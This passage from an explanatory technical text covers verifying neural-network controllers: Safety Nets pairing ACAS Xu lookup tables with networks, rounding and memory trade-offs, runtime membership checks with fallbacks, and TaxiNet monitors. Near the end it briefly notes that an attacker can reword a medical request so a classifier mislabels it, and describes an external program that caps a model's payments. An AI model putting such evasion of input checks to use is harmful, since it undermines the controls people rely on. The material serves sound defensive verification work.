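3. In use, look for the current input among the stored cells. If it is there, use the stored advice. Otherwise, run the network.

The combined system agrees with the table in every cell, by the covering theorem. The system must switch completely between the two, because blending their outputs, as in continuous routing, could produce an output that matches neither.

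In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built a new version for two simplified open-source systems, one for turning and one for climbing and descending. They describe the 2021 original, by Mathieu Damour and colleagues, as handling only turns, at one pair of speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

| | 2021, turning | 2026, turning | 2026, climbing and descending |
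|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 304,000 boxes | 2.15 million grid points | 36.5 million grid points |
| Check | Three verification tools | Run the network on every point | Run the network on every point |
| Agreement between network and table | 95.4–95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 122–218 MB | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored exceptions | 39–162 kB | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | About 122–218 MB | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
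| Where the guarantee holds | Everywhere in each box | Only at grid points | Only at grid points |

The 2021 version used a fast, approximate verifier first, then slower, exact ones on the boxes it left undecided. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues used no verifiers, since they could run the networks on every one of a finite number of points. They also trained the networks on all of these points, because the aim was to memorise the table and there were no new cases to generalise to.

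Real aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point, so the 2026 system rounds its inputs to the nearest one. The grid for turns has 41 values for the direction to the other aircraft, about 9° apart, so rounding can shift that direction by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 10,000 feet, this shifts the position the system uses for the other aircraft almost 800 feet sideways, further than the 500 feet that count as a near collision. The original systems avoid such shifts by interpolating between table entries. Rounding makes the system's output predictable for every input, but nobody has proved that the advice for the nearest grid point suits the aircraft's actual position.

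The memory saving is also uncertain. Christensen and colleagues compare the totals for their simplified systems with the 4 GiB or more that a table for the full system needs, but the simplified systems have far fewer states. A plain list with one byte for the best advice at each grid point would take about 2.1 MiB for turns and 34.8 MiB for climbing and descending. Both lists are smaller than the corresponding Safety Nets and give the same advice. The researchers estimate that a more compact format for the exceptions would reduce the larger Safety Net to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the corresponding list. The design may well save memory for the full system, but nobody has built one at that size.

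A Safety Net that agrees with the table reproduces any bad advice in it, so agreement does not prove that aircraft avoid each other. In the analysis by Irfan and colleagues, the guaranteed distance between aircraft was smaller with the lookup table than with the networks trained to imitate it. Because ACAS Xu failed in a closed loop, a Safety Net also needs a proof about whole flights. Its finite set of rounded inputs should make this proof easier, since Bak and Tran's backward search relies on the same kind of rounding.

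### Checking inputs while the system runs

When no table has the right answer, the system can reject inputs that no proof covers and hand over to a pilot, an emergency brake or a human reviewer. It needs a quick membership test to tell whether an input lies in a verified cell. If the cell is a box, the test compares each input value with its lower and upper limits.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu describe such checks for ACAS Xu. They used an earlier method that groups known inputs with the same correct advice into clusters, draws a region around each cluster and passes the region to a verifier. This yielded 125 regions in which the network always gives the right advice and another 52 in which it never gives certain kinds of wrong advice. One region contains every input whose five scaled values differ from (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) by at most 0.28 in total, and there the network always advises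 "clear of conflict". Checking whether an input lies in this region takes five subtractions and a sum. An input in none of the regions should trigger a fail-safe action.

The fallback needs a contract too, because it must be safe in every state in which it might take over. Stopping, for example, is a safe fallback for a taxiing aircraft but not for one in flight. Every state in which control passes from the network to the fallback must therefore lie in the fallback's entry set, which is the same condition Ivanov and colleagues impose on track segments.

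Exact membership tests are of little use for photographs, because almost every new image lies outside the tiny boxes around known ones. In the lecture *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu suggests other checks. One is to compute a robustness certificate for each new image as it arrives. This can prove that slightly different images would get the same label, but not that the label is right. Another is to use a detector for images unlike the training data.

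For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues used rules learned from the activity of the network's units to predict when the network would be wrong. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. The network's estimates are more likely to be accurate on images that pass, but passing doesn't prove accuracy because the rules were learned from data.

A category such as "medical question" has no exact edges. If a classifier decides which questions are medical and is wrong 2% of the time, G only usually holds. Two approaches from 2026 give exact tests by describing the cell differently. One uses the verification competition's boxes around medical sentences. It is easy to check whether a question falls inside a box, but a medical question can fall outside the boxes and an unrelated one inside. The other uses formal text patterns, as in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. For example, an assistant could accept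 only questions of the form "What is the maximum daily dose of …?", completed with a drug from a fixed list. A program can check this exactly, but very few of the questions that patients ask fit the pattern.

Developers can also define the cell by the classifier, so that a "medical question" is any request that one fixed classifier labels medical. Membership is then exact by definition, and every request belongs to some cell. Developers can sample real requests with that label and calculate limits on the failure rate, as in the previous section. But an attacker can word a medical request to get a different label, so the tests for the other cells have to include disguised medical requests. Păsăreanu's 2023 lecture lists contracts for language models only as a question for future work.

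A language model's actions are often easier to check than its users' intentions. If every payment has to go through a small separate program that enforces the limit on the running total from the previous section, engineers can prove that the limit holds whatever the model does, without analysing the network, as with TaxiNet's monitor. But no comparable rule can decide whether medical advice is sound.
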